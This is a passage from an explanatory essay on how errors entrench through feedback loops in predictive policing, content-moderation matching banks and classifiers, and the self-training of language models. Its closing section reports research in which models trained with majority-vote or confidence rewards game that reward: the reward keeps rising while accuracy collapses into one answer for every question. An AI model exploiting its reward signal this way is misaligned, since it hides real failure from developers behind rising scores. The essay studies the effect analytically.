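A: 0.1*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*)(1 − *y*).

The urn settles where B's share of these additions equals *y*. The correct value is two-thirds.

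| Weight of residents' reports | Share of records that patrols produce | Patrols sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 66.7% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents all the patrols from going to B, but B still gets some excess patrols as long as discoveries count at all. A stable signal limits the effect of feedback in a similar way in Hardt's formula for retraining.

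How much this matters depends on who produces the records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses accounted for about 80% of reported crimes and police at the scene for about 6%. In the table, that corresponds to an error of less than one percentage point. The urn model therefore gives much more reason to worry about drug possession, which police mostly find themselves, than about burglary. But the model may understate the risk for crimes that residents report. When Ensign and colleagues replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many residents' reports.

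### Discounting what frequent patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn with one extra step. After the officer discovers an incident, someone draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball is the other color. Write *p* for the current share of red balls, and λ_A and λ_B for the two crime rates. The chance of adding a ball on a given day is then

red: *p* × λ_A × (1 − *p*)

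black: (1 − *p*) × λ_B × *p*.

Both contain *p*(1 − *p*), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever is already in the urn.

Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. The officer discovers 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps each incident in A with a 10% chance and each one in B with a 90% chance, leaving about nine from each. This discards about 82 of the 100 records, which makes the estimate noisier. An alternative is to keep every record and divide each area's count by its chance of a visit, giving 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Lenders use the same weighting for rarely approved applicants, and it too fails when the chance is zero.

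The correction works on the data, so a police force could apply it without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm. The uncorrected forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle on the right split, while the corrected ones fluctuated noisily around it. When the records include both discoveries and reports, the researchers discount only the discoveries and give full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit.

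All of this assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, but on each visit officers in A search twice as many people as officers in B and find twice as many offenses. The correction adjusts for the number of visits but not for what officers do on them, so it would send two-thirds of the patrols to A.

### A randomized trial in Los Angeles

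*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The researchers picked the map at random from two, one made by an algorithm and one by a police analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims.

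| Division | Arrests, analyst's map | Black or Latino | Arrests, algorithm's map | Black or Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 80.4% | 1,092 | 80.0% |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 72.4% | 1,531 | 72.4% |
| Southwest | 2,840 | 96.1% | 2,702 | 97.3% |

*Arrests of Black, Latino and white people across each division. The algorithm's figures for North Hollywood are scaled up to match the number of days with the analyst's map.*

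Across the three divisions combined, the small differences in the ethnic mix were well within what chance would produce. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 169 to 326, but the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill.

This is good evidence that switching from the analyst's map to the algorithm's did not immediately change who was arrested, but it does not show that either map was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place and had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They also warn that results could be worse if a system used arrests or crimes that police have more discretion over. According to a note in the published paper, Brantingham and Mohler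 were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

The design could not reveal a slow feedback loop either. Each division alternated between the two kinds of map, so crimes recorded on the algorithm's days were later available to the analyst, and vice versa. To detect a loop, researchers would need to keep some areas on one method for months and compare how their records developed.

### Patrols can lower the count as well as raise it

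The urn model leaves out deterrence. If the presence of officers prevents burglaries, a patrolled area will look safer in the records than it would without patrols, and the next forecast may send officers elsewhere.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes it forecast, which changed the map boxes that officers were told to patrol. The software kept calculating the old boxes, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol. Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or roughly 30%, with no sign that it had moved to neighboring areas, but there was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose.

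Calls about gunshots also rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, an increase roughly equal to their average level. The software used these calls, among other data, to choose the boxes. Patrols could therefore have created opposite feedback loops in the same product at once, by reducing its count of robberies and increasing its count of gunshots.

Other evidence suggests that the link between forecasts and police activity can be weak. The Markup (2021), a news organization, analyzed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties and found that they concentrated on neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in an area were about the same on days when PredPol named it as on days when it didn't. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, or followed them without making more arrests. Only one department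 supplied more than a few days of data on officers' responses, and those data were sparse. A force without reliable records of its patrols could not apply the correction by Ensign and colleagues.

Abandoning the software would not necessarily end the loop, because police have long sent patrols to places with many recorded crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol's algorithm and two versions of this older method, called hot spots policing. All three developed feedback. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some settings the extra police went to white neighborhoods,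 the opposite of the Oakland result. The simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it could show patrols drifting away from the record but could not reveal errors in the record.

### Victims do not all call the police

Residents' reports limit runaway feedback, but they introduce another error if victims in some areas are less likely to report crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, but only 13% of victims had reported it. In the district of Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them had reported it. That is 2.3 reporting victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, so crime looks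 over 50% more common in Kennedy even though a smaller share of its residents were victims.

The researchers simulated six years of crime based on these rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes. Each day the model picked 50 squares, each a kilometer across, as hot spots. It gave Usaquén about 20% of the hot spots the district should have had, and Kennedy 126%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be picked.

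Patrols had no effect on the data in this simulation, so the error did not grow, but it would persist through retraining because each new batch of reports has the same gaps. Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, since reporting can also vary within a district. Few cities have reporting rates even at the district level.

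It is also unsafe to assume the direction of the error. American research reviewed by Akpinar and colleagues found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show how much crime went unreported.

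### Which records the products used

PredPol said it did not use records of arrests, drug offenses or traffic citations. The makers of HunchLab, a competing product, said they forecast property and violent crime from victims' reports. For these products, unequal reporting is probably a bigger problem than a feedback loop between patrols and crime records, although gunshot calls show that the two problems are not always easy to separate.

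Other systems relied more on records of what police had done. A model tested in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012 used recent juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole, along with earlier crimes. Chicago's "heat list" used arrest data to identify people the police thought likely to be involved in violence. In 2013 it had about 400 names, including Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record. A police commander visited him at home to warn him against committing crimes. A list like this can reinforce itself if the extra police attention leads to arrests that raise a person's score.

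### Use and restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Some of the best-known American programs have ended. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and Chicago dropped its list, according to Brewminate, a history website.

Newer American systems select drivers for police to stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol program that searches license plate camera records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles. The Associated Press revealed the program in 2025. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (September 2026) summarizes a 404 Media investigation, which found that Border Patrol units also analyze Americans' financial activity. The units pass the results to local police, who stop people not suspected of any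 specific crime. If the results of these stops are used to refine the system, the new data will show what officers found in the cars it flagged and almost nothing about other cars.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places. In Britain, the campaign group Liberty says in *Demand Limits on Police AI* that police use algorithms to predict where crime will happen and who will commit it. Liberty wants binding rules on the data and compulsory independent testing. Canadian police also continue to use predictive tools. Butt (2026) notes in Law360 Canada that the government has not formally audited the tools' effects on racial discrimination.

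## Content moderation and removals that become labels

A social media platform often has better evidence of its mistakes than a lender or a police force does. It can review a post it removed, and the person who posted it can object. But an error can persist if the platform restores the post without correcting the label that led to its removal.

### From one reviewer to the next classifier

Suppose a journalist posts a photograph of the victims of a terrorist attack, and a reviewer at the platform mistakes it for propaganda. So far the error affects one post, and a second reviewer who reads the caption could correct it. But reviewers often make the same mistakes. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms mostly forbid front-line reviewers to use discretion, and write rules that are as black and white as possible so that reviewers decide alike. If the rule's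 writers forgot about news photographs, many reviewers will make this mistake.

The platform may next add the photograph to a *matching bank*, a collection of images that reviewers have judged to break the rules. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, software usually turns each banked image into a string of characters called a hash and looks for matches among the hashes of other posts. The software can recognize rotated or watermarked copies, but it ignores the caption and the reason for posting. Matching works well for images of child sexual abuse, which are generally illegal whatever the context, but it is risky for a photograph that could be either propaganda or news.

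As a safeguard, the platform can require two reviewers to agree before an image enters the bank. If each wrongly marks 5% of harmless images as violations and their errors are independent, both will make that mistake on only 0.25% of harmless images. If they misread the rule in the same way, the shared error rate stays close to 5%.

Once the photograph is in the bank, the software repeats the error for every copy it finds. A person could check each match before the platform removes anything, but the Center warns that a reviewer who knows a post matched a bank of terrorist material may be more inclined to remove it.

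These removals can become training data. Platforms train classifiers, the models that judge new posts, to predict what reviewers would decide. If a training set contains the photograph and 999 copies of it, one mistake may count 1,000 times. Developers can limit the damage by discarding duplicates and rechecking a random sample of the labels. Otherwise the error may spread further than it could through the bank, because a classifier can also remove photographs of other attacks. Developers would then have to correct the labels and retrain the classifier, as well as delete the bank entry.

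Classifiers also miss exceptions to the rules. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an Instagram post from Brazil that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. (The Board independently reviews content decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.) A classifier removed the post for nudity, although Meta's rules allow such pictures and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved its detection of such signals. Over 30 days in 2023, the change sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. The Board also asked Meta to keep auditing a representative sample of its automated removals, and rated Meta's response "Not Comprehensive."

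An appeal gives the platform another chance to catch the error, but it corrects the label only if someone updates the bank and the training set with the result. It also helps if someone other than the original reviewer hears the appeal. In January 2026 Meta said it was assessing whether it could stop reviewers from ruling on appeals against their own decisions.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. The cartoon showed three officers kicking and beating someone on the ground. A reviewer at Meta mistakenly put the image in a bank meant for material from criminal organizations. In January 2022, software matched the post to the image in the bank, and Meta removed the post. Three views had been recorded, and nobody had reported it.

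According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the user then appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. Meta concluded only after the Board took the case that the cartoon broke neither rule.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. If that rule was in force when the cartoon was added, two reviewers made the same mistake.

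Because the image was in the bank, Meta removed other copies too. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 (98%). The user in the Board's case was apparently among the five who lost. Meta's reviewers had therefore found the cartoon harmless 210 times, but it stayed in the bank. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the user's post came down, but Meta had still not acted on the alert a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the remaining copies and canceled the penalties on the users' accounts.

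This is entrenchment, but unlike a lender that refuses an applicant, Meta had the evidence it needed and didn't use it. A single wrong label caused all the wrong removals, which multiplied as the software found more copies.

Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board was particularly concerned that Meta did not measure the banks' accuracy for each content policy. Meta audited individual banks, so it could not tell whether matching worked better for hate speech than for terrorism, for example. The 98% success rate can't replace those measurements, because it covers only people who chose to appeal the removal of one image.

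### What Meta has done since

The Board made three recommendations, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* gives their status as of June 2026.

| What the Board asked Meta to do | Meta's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck bank entries that lead to many appeals, many of them successful | Accepted in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it if it is harmless | Accepted in part | In progress |
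| Publish the rate of mistaken bank entries for each policy | Declined | No further updates |

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes the changes behind the first two responses. Some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker," which pauses a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals if these make up a reasonable share of the total. Meta also puts harmless images in "ignore" banks so the software won't remove them again. For some established banks, staff pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. A circuit breaker like this would probably have caught the cartoon if someone had then reviewed the paused entry.

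Meta argued that error rates for the banks would mislead the public, because a later step can fix a mistake made in an earlier one. A bank's error rate would indeed overstate the number of posts that stay down. But in the cartoon case the later step fixed 210 posts and left the mistake in the bank, and a published error rate could have helped expose that mistake.

In a 2025 decision about symbols associated with hate groups, the Board wrote that Meta had responded to the cartoon case by building a system to detect spikes in wrongful removals. The Board asked for a similar system for banned symbols, and Meta was still assessing the idea in June 2026. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta said it was compiling data on enforcement accuracy but would share the data only confidentially with the Board.

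Wrong removals can also lead to people losing their accounts. The Board's paper on automation notes that violations can accumulate quickly under automated enforcement, until the platform disables the account. The Board received more than 750 public comments in its first case about an account ban, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Many came from people who had lost accounts and thought that no human had been involved, even in the appeal. The comments do not establish whether a faulty bank entry or classifier caused the bans. The Board decided the case in June 2026. It found that Meta had been right to ban a user who threatened a journalist, but it had concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026).

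### Past rulings that vote on new posts

Platforms are giving more of this work to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) lists news reports from June 2026 that Meta was using these models to review content. According to one report, AI was replacing 50% of human reviews.

A different approach is to keep past rulings in a library and look them up directly. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app RedNote. One model picks out a post's topic, main claim and most suspicious phrases. A second model turns these into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000 and gives the post the most common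 label among those that are similar enough to it. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

Senior moderators label the first cases. In each of five rounds, other moderators relabel a random 10% of the cases without seeing the original labels, and the batch passes only if the two sets of labels agree more than 95% of the time. Once the system is running, moderators check a sample of the logged posts, and a batch can join the library if at least 95% of the labels in the sample match the moderators' own judgments.

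The test can catch careless labels, labels that predate a rule change, and frequent mistakes by the system, as long as the moderators recognize them. How strict it is depends on the sample size. If moderators would reject 10% of a large batch, a sample of 100 passes about 6% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 39%.

Comparing the recorded labels with moderators' judgments won't reveal mistakes that both share, however large the sample is. If moderators are right about 90% of posts, labels that agree with them 95% of the time could be anywhere from 85% to 95% accurate. Lu and colleagues note that this agreement measures consistency between annotations, not the accuracy of the model. They describe the check on the first cases as double-blind, but don't describe the later audits that way. A moderator who can see the recorded label may be inclined to accept it.

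A mistake that the moderators would recognize can also get past the test if it is confined to one kind of post. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 logged posts in a batch quote an insult in order to condemn it, and the system has wrongly labeled all 40 as violations. The other labels are right. Moderators who check 100 posts will find about four errors, so the batch has roughly an 80% chance of passing. Even if they correct those errors, about 36 wrong labels enter the library. When someone next quotes an insult to condemn it, most of the 16 nearest cases may be these, and the post will then be removed by majority vote. A 4% error rate across the batch can become an error rate near 100% for one kind of speech. If the log then records the new removals as violations, later batches can pass in the same way.

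CaseLaw did better than the alternatives on its developers' own benchmark of 50,000 RedNote posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators sorted into four levels of risk. A rule change then altered the labels of 10,000 posts. The developers updated the labels in CaseLaw's library but did not change its models. The table shows average precision (the share of posts given a label that should have it) and average recall (the share of posts that should have a label and get it).

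| System | Original rules: precision / recall | New rules: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also retrieves examples | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| A language model trained on labeled posts | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

The share of high-risk posts that CaseLaw caught fell more than the averages did, from 90.1% under the original rules to 83.8% under the new ones. All these figures measure agreement with the moderators who labeled the benchmark, not accuracy.

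Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can magnify related labeling errors and dominate a vote. When 75% of the cases in the library had near-duplicates, a combined score for precision and recall fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. A library of only 5,000 cases scored 72.3%, so the extra copies seem to have made the results worse. This matters on social networks, where people repeatedly post the same material.

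A library of precedents has an advantage over a trained classifier, because moderators can see its labels and change them without retraining anything. But they have to find all the relevant cases, since correcting one of 16 wrong precedents leaves 15 votes for the wrong answer.

### When language models replace human raters

A platform or researcher can also use a language model to produce the labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this on 1.25 million news comments that human raters had already judged. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the raters.

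Haiku often mistook direct address for hostility. It classed "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you." Among comments the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" as toxic too readily. People who reply to each other naturally say "you" more often, so the bias changed what the data seemed to show about conversations. By Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points with each further level of reply, but by the raters' labels, it fell by 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering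 made the rise larger.

Overall agreement with the raters did not reveal the problem. Yue and Vance measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Haiku and Gemma, a model from Google, each flagged as many comments as the raters did, Haiku agreed with the raters more (0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with each reply, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling. Yue and Vance prove that the labels of even a model with a κ of 0.9 could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

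Haiku was much more consistent with itself. When it labeled about 60,000 of the comments a second time, only 2.4% of its labels changed (κ = 0.93). A majority vote among human raters partly cancels out their individual mistakes, but running the same model again mostly repeats its mistakes.

Yue and Vance studied how people measure toxicity, not how platforms remove posts. But if a platform trained its next classifier on labels like these, the classifier would probably learn their bias, because the bias is systematic. Of 1,000 harmless comments that use "you" four or more times, about 510 would enter the training set labeled toxic.

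### A right answer that depends on the rules

Whether a post should stay up depends on the platform's rules, unlike whether a borrower repaid, which is a matter of fact. The correct label is the one the current rules require when someone applies them correctly, so a rule change can make an old label wrong even though nobody made a mistake. In the RedNote benchmark, the rule change altered 20% of the labels, so a model that reproduced every old label would be 80% accurate under the new rules.

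One response is to give the model the written policy along with each post. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained a small language model, CoPE, to work this way and found it at least as accurate as far larger models across seven kinds of harmful content. A platform can then change its rules by editing the text instead of collecting thousands of new labels. This approach deals with outdated labels, but someone still has to check that the model applies the policy as its writers intended.

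Careful people also disagree about what the rules require. A 2025 decision by Meta's Oversight Board covered a post that combined an emblem called the Kolovrat with talk of Slavic pride. Meta removed it as a "reference" to a hateful ideology. A majority of the Board thought the post went further and glorified white nationalism, while a minority thought it broke no rule. A record marked only "removed" leaves out both the disagreement and the two different reasons for removal. A later test against that label would count the minority's view as an error.

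How an institution combines different opinions can also change the result. In Yue and Vance's data, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one when all of a comment's raters decided its label, and 1.63 times as likely when a single rater did.

Despite this kind of disagreement, some decisions are not a matter of opinion. Meta, the Board and nearly all the reviewers who heard the appeals agreed that the Colombian cartoon was harmless.

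### Treating like cases alike

Consistency has some value even when nobody can prove which answer is right. If two people post the same joke in the same setting and the platform removes only one, it has treated one of them unfairly. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research showing that classifiers of similar accuracy can disagree about the same post because of minor choices during development, such as the random numbers used to start training. Users can predict consistent decisions more easily, and a platform can more easily reverse them together, as Meta did when it restored the other copies of the cartoon.

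When the Oversight Board rules on a post, its charter requires Meta to consider applying the ruling to identical content with "parallel context." Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021) distinguishes such content from similar content that raises the same policy questions. A matching bank can establish that two images are the same, but not that their contexts are parallel. For example, it could match a photograph in a news report to the same photograph in a recruitment post.

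A system can give the same answer every time and still be inaccurate. Lu and colleagues compared ways of preparing posts for their library. When they used the original text, precision and recall were identical in all five runs, but precision was only 66–67%. When a language model summarized each post first, the results varied slightly between runs, but precision rose to 73–74%. Their purpose-built model gave repeatable results with higher precision, at 86–88%.

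Consistency also affects how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 harmless images each have 1,000 copies online, and reviewers wrongly condemn a harmless image 10% of the time. If they judge every copy separately and their mistakes are independent, they remove about 10,000 copies, or roughly 100 of each image. If they judge each image once and a bank applies the decision to every copy, the platform still removes about 10,000 copies on average, but these are all the copies of about ten images. If one of the ten is a cartoon about police violence, nobody on the platform can see it, and the removal records contain no conflicting decisions to suggest a mistake until someone appeals.

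## Models trained on their own outputs

In self-training, a model learns from labels that it or an earlier version of it produced. Unlike a matching bank, it may therefore repeat decisions that no person ever made. AI developers do this on purpose to save the cost of labels, and by accident when they train on web pages that other models wrote. Hardt's retraining formula predicts that a model trained only on its own outputs will not change. Real models change, sometimes for the better, and researchers have traced many of these changes to how developers sample the models' outputs, train them and reward them.

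### Why training on exact samples has no average effect

A language model gives every possible answer *y* a probability, *p*(*y*). Training on an answer moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises log *p*(*y*), written ∇log *p*(*y*). If the training answers come from the model itself, each one turns up with probability *p*(*y*), so the average push is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

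The first step holds because ∇log *p* equals ∇*p*/*p*. The last holds because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" 20% of the time, and a single score determines how often it gives each answer. When the model is trained on its own answers, each "Sydney" raises the score by 0.2 and each "Canberra" lowers it by 0.8. The average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the model still answers "Sydney" 80% of the time, and training entrenches the error without increasing it.

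Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, use this argument to look for the causes of drift. The argument applies only to the average, since any finite batch of samples still adds noise. But it implies that a steady drift must come from a difference between real training and the ideal, and they identify two such differences.

Truncated sampling can make a model trained on its own outputs more confident in its most likely answer. Developers often restrict a model to the most likely next words, those that together make up 95% of the probability, because the rest produce odd text. If "Sydney" had a 96% chance of being the next word, the model would choose it every time, and every training example would raise that probability.

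The other is repetition. If a model trains twice on the same answer, such as "Canberra", the second pass uses a sample drawn before the first pass changed the model. The updates no longer cancel out, and the model moves toward the answer it happened to draw.

### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues measured both effects on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each round, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained twice on those answers. They tracked its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next words. After four rounds, entropy on its own answers had fallen 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117.

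| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling (the standard method) | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers, truncated sampling | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | 1 |

The third row involves as much training as the fourth, so repetition has an effect beyond the extra training it brings. Truncation also reinforces itself. At the start, one option already had at least 95% of the probability at 73% of the words, which left the sampler no real choice. After five rounds, this was true of 90%. With both shortcuts removed, entropy stayed flat, as the zero-gradient argument predicts, though this result comes from only one run.

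Over five rounds, the model's accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions that it never trained on hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But a test of overall accuracy would have missed a larger drop among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident, where accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or about eight more mistakes in 120 answers.

The model also became more overconfident. This was hard to measure because the starting model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 57%. Sumit and colleagues first corrected for this by dividing the model's scores by a number, called a *temperature*, before converting them into probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 4 reduces a confidence of 98% to 73% without changing which option comes first. The researchers kept the temperature fitted to the starting model. After five rounds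 of standard self-training, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

Their correction for later rounds needs no new labels. The developer uses labeled questions once, to fit the starting model's temperature, and records the average entropy of the model's answers at that temperature. After each round, the developer adjusts the new model's temperature until its average entropy on the same questions matches the recorded value.

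In the standard loop, entropy matching did not change the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), which was 0.090 with both the old temperature and the new one. It helped when a training method had shifted confidence further. One method, which gives less weight to words the model already predicts confidently, left the model underconfident by 13 points. Entropy matching then cut the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 for a temperature fitted on fresh labels.

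Entropy matching restores the starting model's level of confidence, so it works only while that level still suits the model's accuracy. If accuracy had fallen to 40%, entropy matching would still have set confidence at a level suited to 57% accuracy. It also does not correct wrong answers.

Training a model only on its most confident answers is a common precaution, but it may make overconfidence worse. In a single run, the model trained on the half of its answers it was most confident about, and its confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy. With the same amount of training on a random half, its confidence and accuracy stayed almost equal. The direction of the effect makes sense, since the first method trains the model on the answers it was already surest of.

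### Self-distillation and model collapse

Self-distillation is an older form of self-training in which a new model learns to reproduce an earlier one's outputs. In 2020 Hossein Mobahi, Mehrdad Farajtabar and Peter Bartlett showed that, for models trained with a penalty on complexity, each round of self-distillation in effect strengthens the penalty. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but many rounds leave a model too simple to capture the true pattern in the data.

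A simplified version with a fixed penalty of 1 shows why. Each round multiplies a pattern of strength *d* in the data by *d*/(*d* + 1). A strong pattern, with *d* = 99, keeps 99% of its size per round, and a weak one, with *d* = 1, keeps half. After five rounds, 95% of the strong pattern and 3% of the weak one remain. After 100 rounds, only 37% of the strong pattern is left. Random mistakes in the labels tend to form weak patterns, which disappear first. A consistent prejudice can form a strong pattern and last as long as the signal.

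Model collapse is a more drastic loss. According to Sumit and colleagues, several groups reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose rare content and eventually perform worse. Rare content can disappear by chance alone. If a fact appears in one text in 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 texts for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those texts cannot learn it.

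Other work in 2024 found that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevents collapse. Suppose a model estimates a single average, and each new batch of data brings a random error of typical size 1. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds their typical total is √100, or 10. If each model learns from all the batches so far, the error from batch *k* counts for only 1/*k*, and the typical total is the square root of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.3. Keeping the original data prevents this buildup of random error, but it also preserves any mistakes in that data.

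### Rewarding the majority answer

Since 2025, much of the research on self-training has used reinforcement learning. A model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Normally the program compares the final answer with a known correct one. A majority-vote reward replaces the correct answer with the model's own most common one. If the model draws *N* solutions,

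reward = 1 if a solution's answer is the most frequent of the *N* answers, and 0 otherwise.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to one problem. Let *p* be the share of the model's solutions that reach the majority answer. Training normally includes a penalty, of weight λ, for moving away from the current model. Under that penalty, the best new model multiplies the probability of every rewarded solution by *e*^(1/λ) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The majority's new share is

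*p*′ = *p* *e*^(1/λ) / (*p* *e*^(1/λ) + 1 − *p*).

With λ = 1, the majority answer's share grows from 40% to 64%, then 83%, 93% and 97%. In practice, each update moves the share only part of that distance. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share, the model ends up giving that answer every time, whether it is right or wrong. They call this sharpening.

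Sharpening can raise accuracy without adding knowledge. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the model's most common answer is right, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 30% of the time. A single attempt at each problem gets 42% right on average. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most common answer, so it gets 60% right but never solves the other 40 problems. Imitating the selectors in the invented admissions round had the same effect, since it removed their random errors but made the errors they shared permanent.

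He et al. checked this by training a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct for only three problems. For the other 22, it strengthened the model's existing preference, whether right or wrong.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

When He and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 competition problems with a majority-vote reward, it at first matched or outperformed a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied four main settings across five rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence, and nearly every combination eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

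Accuracy falls because all the problems share one set of parameters and the reward does not depend on the question. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore receives the maximum reward. If training sharpened the answers to each problem separately, accuracy in the example of 100 problems would rise to 60% and stay there.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had observed this earlier in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Their model's accuracy on competition problems peaked after about 400–600 steps, at roughly twice its starting level. The reward then jumped and accuracy collapsed. By the end, the model was writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

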